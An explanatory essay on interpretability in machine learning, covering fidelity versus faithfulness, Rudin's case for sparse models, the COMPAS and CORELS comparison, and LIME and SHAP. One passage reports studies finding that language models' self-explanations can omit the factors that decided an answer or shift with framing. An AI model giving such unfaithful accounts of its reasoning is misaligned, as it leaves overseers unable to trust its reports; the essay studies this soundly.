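# Accuracy versus human-meaningfulness in explanations of large models, and whether sparse interpretable models can suffice

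## What an explanation of a model is, and the two standards it is held to

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account, meant for people, of how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. It should be true of the model, and the person who receives it should be able to follow and use it. A single account of a small model can often meet both standards. For large models the two standards conflict, and researchers have argued since at least 2001 over which to relax, and whether either must be relaxed.

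A model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. A lender's model takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment record and returns "approve" or "refuse". A language model takes in text and returns an estimate of what comes next. When the data form a table, each column given to the model, such as age, is called an input variable.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for a person to follow or if its owner keeps its workings secret. Either condition can hold without the other, as when a company hides a three-line formula or publishes a network that nobody can read. An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people who know the field can follow how it reaches its outputs. A short list of if-then rules would usually qualify, as would a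 small decision tree, which is a chart of yes/no questions leading to an answer.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished model, usually a black box, produced by a separate method or a second model. It may cover the whole model or only one decision, such as a lender's refusal of an applicant. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an interface between the person and the decision-maker that meets both standards at once: it is an accurate stand-in for the model, and a person can understand it.

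### Sixteen loan applicants

Suppose a lender's model uses four yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has high income, low debt, a long credit history, and no defaults in that history. The four answers can combine in 16 ways, so take 16 applicants, one for each combination. The model approves applicants who have high income and low debt, or a long history and no defaults. Four applicants meet the first condition and four meet the second, including one who meets both, so the model approves seven and refuses nine.

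Someone might explain the model by saying, "The model approves people with high income and low debt." This explanation matches the model's output in 13 of the 16 cases. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the model, here 81%. The three misses are all people with long, clean histories who lack high income, low debt, or both. Adding "or a long, clean history" makes the explanation exact but doubles its length.

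The short explanation's 81% fidelity is less impressive than it looks, because "It refuses everyone" already agrees with the model on nine of the 16 kinds of applicant. The figure also assumes that each kind is equally common. If the three misjudged kinds make up half of the bank's actual applicants, fidelity drops to 50%, even though neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

Fidelity also varies from one region of the inputs to another. For an applicant with high income, low debt and a short history that includes a default, the short explanation agrees with the model, and it still agrees if any one of her four answers changes, so it is right in all five cases. For an applicant with four good answers, it is right in only three of the five cases, because it wrongly implies that he would be refused the loan if he lost the high income. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced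 LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions, states that fidelity near one case does not imply fidelity everywhere.

### Faithful, plausible, usable

An explanation can match a model's outputs in every case and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Suppose a programmer had built the same loan model as a table of 16 rows, each containing its verdict. The two-clause explanation would still agree with the model on all 16 cases, but the program would only look up a row, without combining income with debt or checking one clause and then the other. The explanation would have perfect fidelity but lack faithfulness, which means describing the computation the model performs.

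With 16 applicants the difference hardly matters, since anyone can check every case. But thirty yes/no variables have more than a billion combinations, and an explanation checked against the model on a few thousand of them could be wrong about the rest. Knowledge of the mechanism would also apply to the untested cases. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the habit of treating fidelity as faithfulness to a tacit assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but the lookup table is a counterexample.

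Jacovi and Goldberg mainly distinguish between faithful explanations, which accurately report a model's reasoning, and plausible ones, which people find convincing. Training a system on thousands of human-written explanations can easily make its own explanations plausible without making them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the attached explanation reports the model's reasoning.

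They invent a case in which a trial with users may fail to catch this. A system highlights the words that supposedly drove its answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays, and their own performance improves, even though every display misrepresents what the model did. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful doesn't help either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

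Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same suspicion to interpretable models. They think the claim that a model explains itself should be tested like any other. Their example is attention, a component of many language networks that computes how heavily to draw on each word of the input. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that interpretation. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect strict faithfulness to remain unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses some information. They ask instead for faithfulness to be judged by degree, for particular tasks or regions of the inputs. This seems right in general, but a model with a simple enough structure can be explained without loss by stating that structure.

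The other standard, human-meaningfulness, is how well a given person can follow an explanation and use it for a task, so it depends on both the explanation and the reader. Guidotti and colleagues point out that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than a loan officer with a week to decide, and that experts may prefer a larger, more detailed model to a small one. They also found that none of the work they surveyed had run real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. Researchers instead used the number of rules or the depth of a tree as a proxy for comprehension.

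### Why "short" depends on the reader

A second loan model, which approves an applicant when an odd number of the four answers are yes, shows the problem with counting. No lender would use this rule, but it is a valid function of the same four input variables.

An explanation that leaves out any one of the four variables is right about exactly 8 of the 16 applicants, however it uses the other three. The applicants form eight pairs whose members differ only in the missing answer. One extra yes changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so the model approves one member of each pair and refuses the other. The explanation gives both members the same output, so it is right about only one of them. The explanation "It refuses everyone" is also right about 8. An accurate explanation made of if-then rules about the four answers needs eight rules, each naming all four variables.

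Yet "an odd number" is only three words long, and anyone who knows odd from even can apply it without a mistake. The phrase can be this short because the reader already knows what "odd" means. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the same observation about chess players, who would need paragraphs to discuss forks and pins without those words. They conclude that people will need new words for the patterns that machines use and humans have never named. The parity model is an easy case because the word already exists.

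It also shows that a convincing explanation is not always a usable one. "An odd number" lets a reader predict every decision, but no applicant would accept it as a reason. "High income and low debt" is what an applicant expects to hear, but it is wrong about the first model's decisions for three people in sixteen.

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative values into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the units pass on are called activations, and they depend on the input.

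GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. A person reading one per second would take about 5,500 years to finish. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights.

Anyone with the weights can calculate every step of a network's computation exactly. Hewitt and colleagues observe that this computation is a complete program of the network's behaviour, yet nobody counts having it as understanding the network. It meets the standard of accuracy perfectly but isn't meaningful to any human reader.

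A quick way to explain a language model's answer is to ask the model why it gave it. The reply will normally be fluent, but fluency doesn't show that it is faithful, and recent evidence is mixed. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects findings that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that decided the answer. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the framing altered what models reported about their own state, even though the state stayed the same. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

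Model size may also help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own answer, and larger models succeeded more often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a steady gain with size in one family of models but no clear trend among proprietary ones.

These encouraging results concern only the model's outputs. A self-explanation that improves prediction carries information about the model, but it could still misdescribe the computation, just as the two-clause rule misdescribes the lookup table. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations at all.

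### Where the dispute began

This disagreement is older than large language models. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. He placed 98% of statisticians in the first, which assumes a simple equation for how nature produced the data and draws conclusions from it. The second, which he favored, treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for the procedure that predicts best.

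Breiman's favourite evidence came from decision trees. He once showed Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, and overheard one say afterwards that he had always known a certain district was dragging its feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He then grew forests, in which many slightly randomised trees vote on the answer. The error fell from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4% for a forest on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because a vote among a hundred trees is too complicated to trace. He wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and that it is better to get accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

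He also noticed that choosing five variables out of thirty gives about 140,000 possible equations, and that often many of them predict almost equally well but differ in which variables matter. This complicates the preference for simple models. Each equation is easy to read, but a reader who understands one completely may have learned rather little about the world.

In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, opened a funding programme. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The next day, Gunning showed prospective applicants a chart plotting accuracy against explainability in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The chart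 is labelled "notional", and Rudin later objected that no data lay behind it. It illustrates a belief that has to be tested empirically.

The horizontal axis also has a problem, which Lipton (2016) identified in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Model types such as "decision trees" and "neural nets" have no fixed place on a scale of explainability, because explainability depends on the size of the particular model and on what its inputs mean to the reader. In the strictest sense, Lipton suggested, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in reasonable time. A linear model, which multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results, meets that standard with five variables but not with thousands. Long rule lists and deep trees also fail it, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than any of these. Even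 a single weight can mislead. The weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age or infancy.

There are four positions on how to respond to these difficulties. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, which removes the need for a separate explanation. Defenders of approximate explanations reply that an explanation can leave things out, or even state some falsely, and still give people real understanding of a model too complicated to grasp in full. Others would rely on testing, arguing that good evidence about how a system performs can justify using it even when nobody understands how it works. A fourth group wants to analyze the inner workings of trained networks by looking for patterns in the activations that represent something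 a person can name, then tracing how the network computes with them.

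## Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that cannot replace the black box it explains must be wrong somewhere, because it must differ from what the black box computes. An explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would equal the black box, so the owner could discard the original and keep the explanation. If people could follow that explanation, the original was an interpretable model all along.

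How much this matters depends on what people do with the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin complains that its user can't tell when. A bank can see the mismatch when its model has refused someone the explanation would have approved, but people often want explanations for cases the model hasn't decided yet. In the sixteen-applicant example, the man with four good answers might stay in a job he hates because the short explanation wrongly implies that he wouldn't get the loan with a lower income, and he couldn't detect the error from anything he has seen.

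Rudin concludes that someone who can't trust the explanations can't trust the black box either. This step is weaker because it holds only for a person who has no other reason to trust the model, and a long record of correct predictions could be such a reason.

The dilemma applies mainly to models that are black boxes because they are complicated. A secret model may well have a short and exact explanation, namely its own formula, but its owner won't publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check any explanation they receive.

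### Explanations that leave too much out

An explanation can also be accurate but tell people very little. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two such maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. Researchers demonstrating these methods often print only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the saliency map to an estate agent who says only that a house's price comes from its roof and backyard. A useful agent would compare the roof and yard with those of similar houses.

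Rudin also objects to counterfactual explanations, which name a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. Applicants need the change that is easiest for them, but a lender doesn't know whether an applicant would find it easier to pay off $5,000 or to find a job that pays $500 more a week, and the applicant may not know either without trying.

Rudin also objects that it is hard to combine a black-box model's score with information the model leaves out. Many American courts use COMPAS, which scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend but leaves out the current charge. Judges have to adjust the score for the charge themselves, but they can't work out by how much without the formula. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the charge is missing. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a man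 charged with kidnapping who had the lowest possible score because he had no earlier offences.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 fields. If clerks get 1% of fields wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). The risk to any single score is lower. In Rudin and colleagues' breakdown, each COMPAS reoffending score uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages, so at the same error rate about 25% of scores would have at least one wrong input. For a model with three inputs, the figure would be 3%.

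Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed such a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the authorities had refused him parole. He couldn't show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. Short, public models don't prevent such mistakes altogether. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that officials have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a fully public score with nine factors. But anyone can check a public score by redoing the sum.

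### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts consult on bail, parole and sentencing. It rates each defendant from 1 to 10. Experts designed it from surveys without a standard machine-learning method. Rudin thinks its documentation describes a formula simple enough for people to read, and that COMPAS is a black box only because Northpointe keeps the details secret.

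Angelino and colleagues, a group that includes Rudin, asked whether a transparent model could do the same job. They wrote CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, and ran it on 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. One of the lists it found reads, in full:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
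2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

The last line is a default, so the list counts as three rules.

Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, fitted a list to nine of them and tested it on the tenth, repeating this with each part as the test. The ten lists were all similar to the one above, and their predictions were correct for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. This gap is much smaller than the standard deviation across the test parts, which was nearly two percentage points. Random forests and other standard methods did no better. A two-rule CORELS list that used age and prior offences, but not sex,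 performed about as well. Dressel and Farid later reached a similar accuracy with a linear formula that used the same two inputs.

This is good evidence that the rest of the questionnaire did not improve accuracy in Broward County, at least for yes/no predictions. It doesn't quite show that three rules could replace COMPAS everywhere, because the lists were trained on Broward County's own records and a yes/no test ignores the finer distinctions in a ten-point score. Neither model is very good, since both are wrong about one person in three.

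The errors of COMPAS and the rule lists also differ by race in similar ways. Both wrongly predict reoffending more often for Black defendants and more often miss white defendants who do reoffend. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so a model that uses only age and record could produce this pattern. Making the model readable didn't make it fair, but it did let people see exactly which rules they were arguing about.

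### What ProPublica's regression could not show

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, partly because of its uneven error rates. ProPublica also built a statistical model of the COMPAS scores using age, criminal history, sex and race, and race had a large weight in the model. ProPublica concluded that being Black raised a person's score even when age and record were the same.

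Rudin treats ProPublica's model as a post-hoc explanation that may closely match the original model's predictions without reflecting how that model makes them. Suppose a risk model uses only age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in these data, so a second model built on race would often agree with the first. It would still be false to tell a defendant that the first model rated him high-risk because he was Black.

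Rudin, Wang and Coker proposed how this could have happened. They plotted people's raw COMPAS scores against their ages and traced the lowest score at each age, which often belonged to someone with no criminal history. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age, so these lowest scores should lie on a straight line. Instead, they fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from there to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

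A straight line can't follow that bend. On the estimated curve, age contributes −1.30 to the score at 20, −2.24 at 40 and −2.80 at 60. A straight line between the values at 20 and 60 gives −2.05 at 40, which is too high by about 0.19. A line fitted to all the defendants would tend to be too low for the youngest and too high for the middle-aged. In Broward County the median Black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33, so a variable for race can correct some of this error, and would then receive a nonzero weight even if COMPAS never used race.

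Next they subtracted the estimated effect of age from the score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race cut the typical error of a random forest from 0.533 to 0.524 on the general reoffending score, and that of boosted trees from 0.520 to 0.506. A model without race therefore matches COMPAS almost as well as a model with it, and an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race.

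It doesn't prove the opposite either. Including race reduced the error slightly in all eight comparisons, across four methods and two scores. The researchers also lacked the answers about work, education and drug use, which they expected to correlate strongly with race. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are taken into account, but acknowledged that outsiders couldn't verify their reconstruction. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues still described the dependence as unclear. Because both sides were explaining a formula they couldn't see, the dispute is a better argument for publishing the formula than for either side's account of it.

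As part of her remedy, Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, because they describe how a model's outputs vary with its inputs without describing how the model calculates them.

### Finding the best small model

CORELS chooses among rule lists by looking for the lowest value of

error + λ × size

Here "error" is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, "size" is the number of rules, and λ (lambda) is the amount of accuracy one would give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules with 33% error has a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, and a list of ten rules with 30% error has a total of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the three-rule list is preferred even though it makes more mistakes. If λ is 0.004, the totals are 0.342 and 0.340, and the longer list is narrowly preferred. Somebody therefore has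 to choose λ. For Broward County, Angelino and colleagues set it at 0.005, so each extra rule had to correct the predictions for at least about 31 of the roughly 6,200 people in a training set.

The formula is simple, but finding the list that minimises it is very hard. CORELS had about 122 candidate conditions for Broward County, and the order of the rules matters. It finished the search in 36 seconds. Checking every list of up to ten rules would have required about 5 × 10²⁰ evaluations, which the researchers estimated would take about 21 million years of computing.

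It saves this time by building lists one rule at a time and ruling out whole families of them early. The first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't undo earlier rules' mistakes. Those mistakes, plus λ for each rule so far, set a minimum score for every longer list that begins the same way. If that minimum is worse than the score of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the whole family. It can raise the minimum further by looking for people with identical inputs and different outcomes, because no rule list can be right about all of them. Once CORELS has examined or eliminated every candidate, it has proved that no list built from those conditions scores better on the training data than the best one it found.

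Older methods choose whichever condition helps most at each step and never go back to correct a bad choice. On a classic test problem called Monk 2, CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, produced a tree with 16 endpoints that classified about 69.4% of new cases correctly. GOSDT, a 2020 program that searches for the best tree overall, found one with nine endpoints that classified about 73.2% correctly. Someone who had seen only the CART tree might have blamed decision trees in general for errors caused by CART's search method.

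Better search has limits too. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that the best programs for finding the best possible decision tree could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no variables in a reasonable time, such as ten minutes. This task is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that always stays fast as the problem grows.

The same approach can produce scoring systems, in which a person adds up a few whole-number points. Doctors have devised hundreds of these by hand. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess's parole score gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Rudin's example estimates the chance that police will arrest someone within three years of release from prison. It adds one point each for two or more prior arrests, a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and being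 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A fifth item, also about prior arrests, can add another point.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Among people with no prior arrests, a 22-year-old scores 1 and has an estimated risk of 50%, a 30-year-old scores 0 and has 26.9%, and a 45-year-old scores −1 and has 11.9%. The formula is risk = 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

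The "size" of a scoring system is the number of input variables with non-zero points. If each variable can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10, it has 21 possible values, so 20 candidate variables allow about 3 × 10²⁶ different scoring systems. Computing the best decimal weights is easy, but Rudin reports that rounding them to whole numbers tends to produce inaccurate models. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand, adding and dropping variables and rounding their weights. RiskSLIM, the program behind the example above, can find the best or nearly the best system within minutes for a moderate number of variables.

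### The New York power grid

Rudin came to these views through a practical failure. Early in her career she worked with Con Edison, New York's power company, to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. About 1% of Manhattan's manholes did so each year. The records went back to the 1890s and included barely readable repair tickets and undocumented tables. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she called her first attempt, which used a black box, "a disaster" because it recommended repairs that made no sense.

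She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers. As she recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, the engineers noticed that one model depended on the number of neutral cables and told her this couldn't be right. They were right, and the cause was a flaw in the database. Her team repaired the data, fitted new models and showed them to the engineers again. The team's most accurate final models were sparse and used input variables the team had constructed along the way.

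Her claim that interpretability often improves accuracy draws on this experience. The improvement came mostly from repairing the data. Rudin writes that the methods differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the dataset. So the New York work is a good reason to use a readable model while the data are still suspect, as they usually are at the start of a project. It is weaker evidence that the final model must be readable, since a black box refitted to the repaired data might have improved as much. Rudin allows black boxes during development, for example to find out what accuracy is possible.

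### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin gives a commercial reason why courts haven't replaced COMPAS, even if a three-rule list does as well. Nobody can charge much for three short rules, and a company that sells secret predictions doesn't bear the harm when a wrong one keeps someone in prison for extra years. In her view, a right to an explanation, of the kind many people read into European data-protection law, wouldn't change this, because it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete.

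She therefore suggested a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one may deploy a black box when an interpretable model that performs equally well exists. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. A government or charity could replace the lost licence fees by paying a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. She conceded that applying the rule too broadly might drive companies out of fields where machine learning could help.

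Her milder proposal would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy, if any, was worth the opacity.

Good interpretable models are hard to find, which is a problem for both proposals. A company that tries one quick decision tree and gets a poor result hasn't shown that none exists, and a seller of black boxes has little reason to try harder. Rudin expected fear of public criticism to keep companies honest about this. That seems optimistic unless outsiders can get the data and run the search themselves, as Angelino and colleagues could in Broward County because ProPublica had published the records.

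### Where she would accept a black box

In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models, but they denied that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The two statements are compatible because sparsity is only one of the constraints that can make a model interpretable. This broad definition of interpretability also makes their claim harder to refute. If short trees are less accurate on some problem, a different kind of model may still count as interpretable, so the claim can be tested only after someone specifies what qualifies for that problem.

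For tabular data, Rudin and colleagues usually want models with few rules or few input variables. They need a different definition of interpretability for photographs, because using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand. For images, they accept neural networks that reach their answers by steps people can inspect, such as comparing part of a new image with part of a stored one.

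They also list cases where a black box is acceptable, such as advertising, where mistakes do little harm, and outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a person can check and correct the result. They would not accept one in self-driving cars, however reliable, because investigators would need to know why a crash happened.

Rudin wrote in her original paper that a high-stakes problem might need a complete black box, but that she had not yet encountered one that did. By April 2026 she was making a bolder claim about fields with uncertain outcomes, such as lending and criminal justice. In a talk described in INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she argued that there is no justification for defaulting to black boxes in these fields when interpretable models perform just as well. She reasoned that noisy data allow many models to predict about equally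 well, and that some of them are likely to be simple.

None of these definitions covers language models. In 2023 Rudin told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had changed her mind about low-stakes uses, because a model that nobody understands is harder to control and so more likely to help spread dangerous misinformation. In August 2026 she told AIhub that nobody has any idea how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for them.

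## The defence of approximate explanations

Philosophers who defend post-hoc explanations accept Rudin's point that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, but they deny that this makes it useless. Scientists learn about gases, economies and animals from models they know to be false, and these philosophers think people can learn about a black box in the same way.

### How LIME and SHAP build an explanation

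LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one decision at a time without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, letting the copies closest to the original count for most. The fitted model is the one that minimises

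Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the black box's output for it, g(z) is the linear model's output, and w(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original.

Take the woman from the sixteen-applicant example who has high income and low debt but a short history that includes a default. Her application has only 16 possible versions, so LIME can try them all instead of drawing a random sample. Suppose each changed answer halves a version's influence. Writing approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the best linear fit is

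score = −0.41 + 0.59 (high income) + 0.59 (low debt) + 0.19 (long history) + 0.19 (no defaults)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a score above 0.5 means approval, this equation agrees with the lender's model on 15 of the 16 kinds of applicant. The one it gets wrong differs from her in all four answers, and so counted for least in the fit.

LIME usually keeps only a few input variables so that the result is readable. If it kept two, they would be income and debt, and the refitted equation would approve people who have both, which is the short explanation given earlier.

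SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For the same woman, it starts from the average approval rate of 44% (seven in 16). It reveals her answers one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and averages how far each answer moves the chance of approval. Her income and her debt each add 35 percentage points, while her short history and her default each subtract 7. Together, the four contributions raise her chance of approval from 44% to 100%.

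Researchers call LIME and SHAP feature-importance or feature-attribution methods, where "feature" means an input variable. "Attribution methods" will do here.

### False models that help people understand

The philosopher Will Fleisher set out the analogy with science in 2022, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, examined whether the leading methods live up to it. Fleisher disputes the argument that an explanation gives little understanding if it computes a different function from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He grants that LIME does both, since a linear equation works nothing like a deep network and won't reproduce every output. But he thinks the same argument would rule out a good deal of accepted science.

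His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The law treats gas molecules as taking up almost no space and exerting no pull on one another. No real gas is like that, yet a student who learns the law understands something new about how gases behave. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealisation, and it makes the important factors easier to see.

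Fleisher names three benefits of idealisations and finds all of them in LIME. They make a model simple enough to grasp, as LIME's short linear equation is. They show what doesn't matter by setting it to an obviously false value, as LIME does when it greys out most of a photograph. They also leave out real influences so that one pattern is easier to see.

Scientists sometimes leave out factors that matter to make a particular pattern easier to see. A vampire bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry neighbour, and biologists explain this with a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. They assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make it harder to see that returning favours benefits bats in the long run. LIME similarly ignores large changes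 to the input, even though they may greatly affect the network's output, because an applicant usually wants to know about small changes.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example of a useful approximate explanation. It applies LIME to a classifier that told wolves from huskies, and the explanation highlights the snow in the background instead of the animals. In the training photographs, wolves appeared with snow. A developer could see from the explanation that the classifier would fail on other photographs, even though LIME's equation did not resemble the network's arithmetic.

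Fleisher admits that a plainly false explanation can also be simple. A simplification deserves trust only if the model containing it also predicts well and survives testing. He allows that explanation methods may rarely meet this standard at present, and claims only that nothing in principle prevents them from doing so. That answers anyone who thinks inexact explanations can never provide understanding, but a judge assessing a particular explanation still needs to know whether it meets the standard.

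### Which distortions are harmless

Sullivan compares the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. In 2021 the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built a model that let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 km, to save computation, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The cut-off put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers had to abandon it. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, so the problem with the Dutch one can't have been falsehood alone.

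Physicists can check what the gas law leaves out by adding it back:

PV = nRT × (1 + B/v + C/v² + …)

Here v is the volume per mole of gas, and B and C correct for the forces between molecules. At low pressure and high temperature v is large, so the corrections nearly vanish and it is reasonable to leave them out, as the simple law does. At high pressure the corrections matter, and physicists use a different equation. In the Dutch model, the distance that road pollution travels affected what people wanted to know.

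Sullivan takes her test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She offers two main ways to apply it to explanations. The first, which she calls "map", requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input. The second, "elimination", requires the black box to reach the same decision after the input variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant to that decision are removed. Either rule can be loosened so that it need only hold with some minimum probability.

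The explanation "high income and low debt" passes elimination for the woman in the example, because the lender approves her whatever her history. It also passes for the man with four good answers, though it misleads him about what would happen if he lost his high income. Elimination shows that the named variables are enough for the decision, but not that the decision depends on them.

Applying the map rule would reveal the mistake, since the explanation gives the wrong output for three kinds of applicant. Sullivan suggests that a successful idealisation may need to satisfy both rules. This is a problem for the defence, because if an explanation matched every output, Rudin would tell the owner to use it in place of the black box. Defenders therefore need a looser map rule and a reason to think the remaining errors are harmless.

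Sullivan judges that the leading methods often fail. She cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method matched the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that measured elimination directly, so she inferred her verdict from other people's results, including the manipulation experiments described below.

Sullivan finds a different problem with counterfactual explanations. They are true statements about the black box, but someone still has to choose which of many possible changes to report. Suppose race made the most difference to a loan refusal. The applicant can't change his race, so an explanation meant to give him something to act on might recommend paying off some debt. That could be sound advice and still hide the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan would accept it if the lender presented it as advice,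 but she notes that researchers often evaluate such advice by asking whether it helps people understand the model.

Advice also has to work outside the model. Changing one input while holding the rest fixed may be fine for studying a formula, but a new job can change a person's income, debts and address together. Most methods for generating this kind of advice don't try to model such connections.

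Sullivan therefore agrees with Rudin that popular explanation methods probably distort things that matter. She disagrees about the remedy, because she thinks researchers could design explanations to pass a suitable test.

### When 10% disagreement matters

Rudin objects that when 10% of an explanation's outputs are wrong, users can't tell which ones. This objection is about what users know, and they can get better at identifying the wrong outputs even if the error rate stays at 10%.

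Suppose an explanation disagrees with a bank's lending model for 100 of 1,000 applicants. If the bank knows that all 100 are among its 200 self-employed applicants, it can rely on the explanation for the other 800 and examine the 200 some other way. If it doesn't know this, it might tell a self-employed applicant that the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, when the rate for self-employed applicants is only 50%. Physicists know roughly where the gas law becomes inaccurate, so they can avoid relying on it there.

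Anyone who can run the black box can also often find the answer by testing it. The man with four good answers wants to know whether he would still qualify on a lower income, and the bank can find out by entering that income. He can't run the model himself, so his risk comes as much from lack of access as from the explanation's inaccuracy. Rudin's inference that someone who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box is strongest for outsiders like him.

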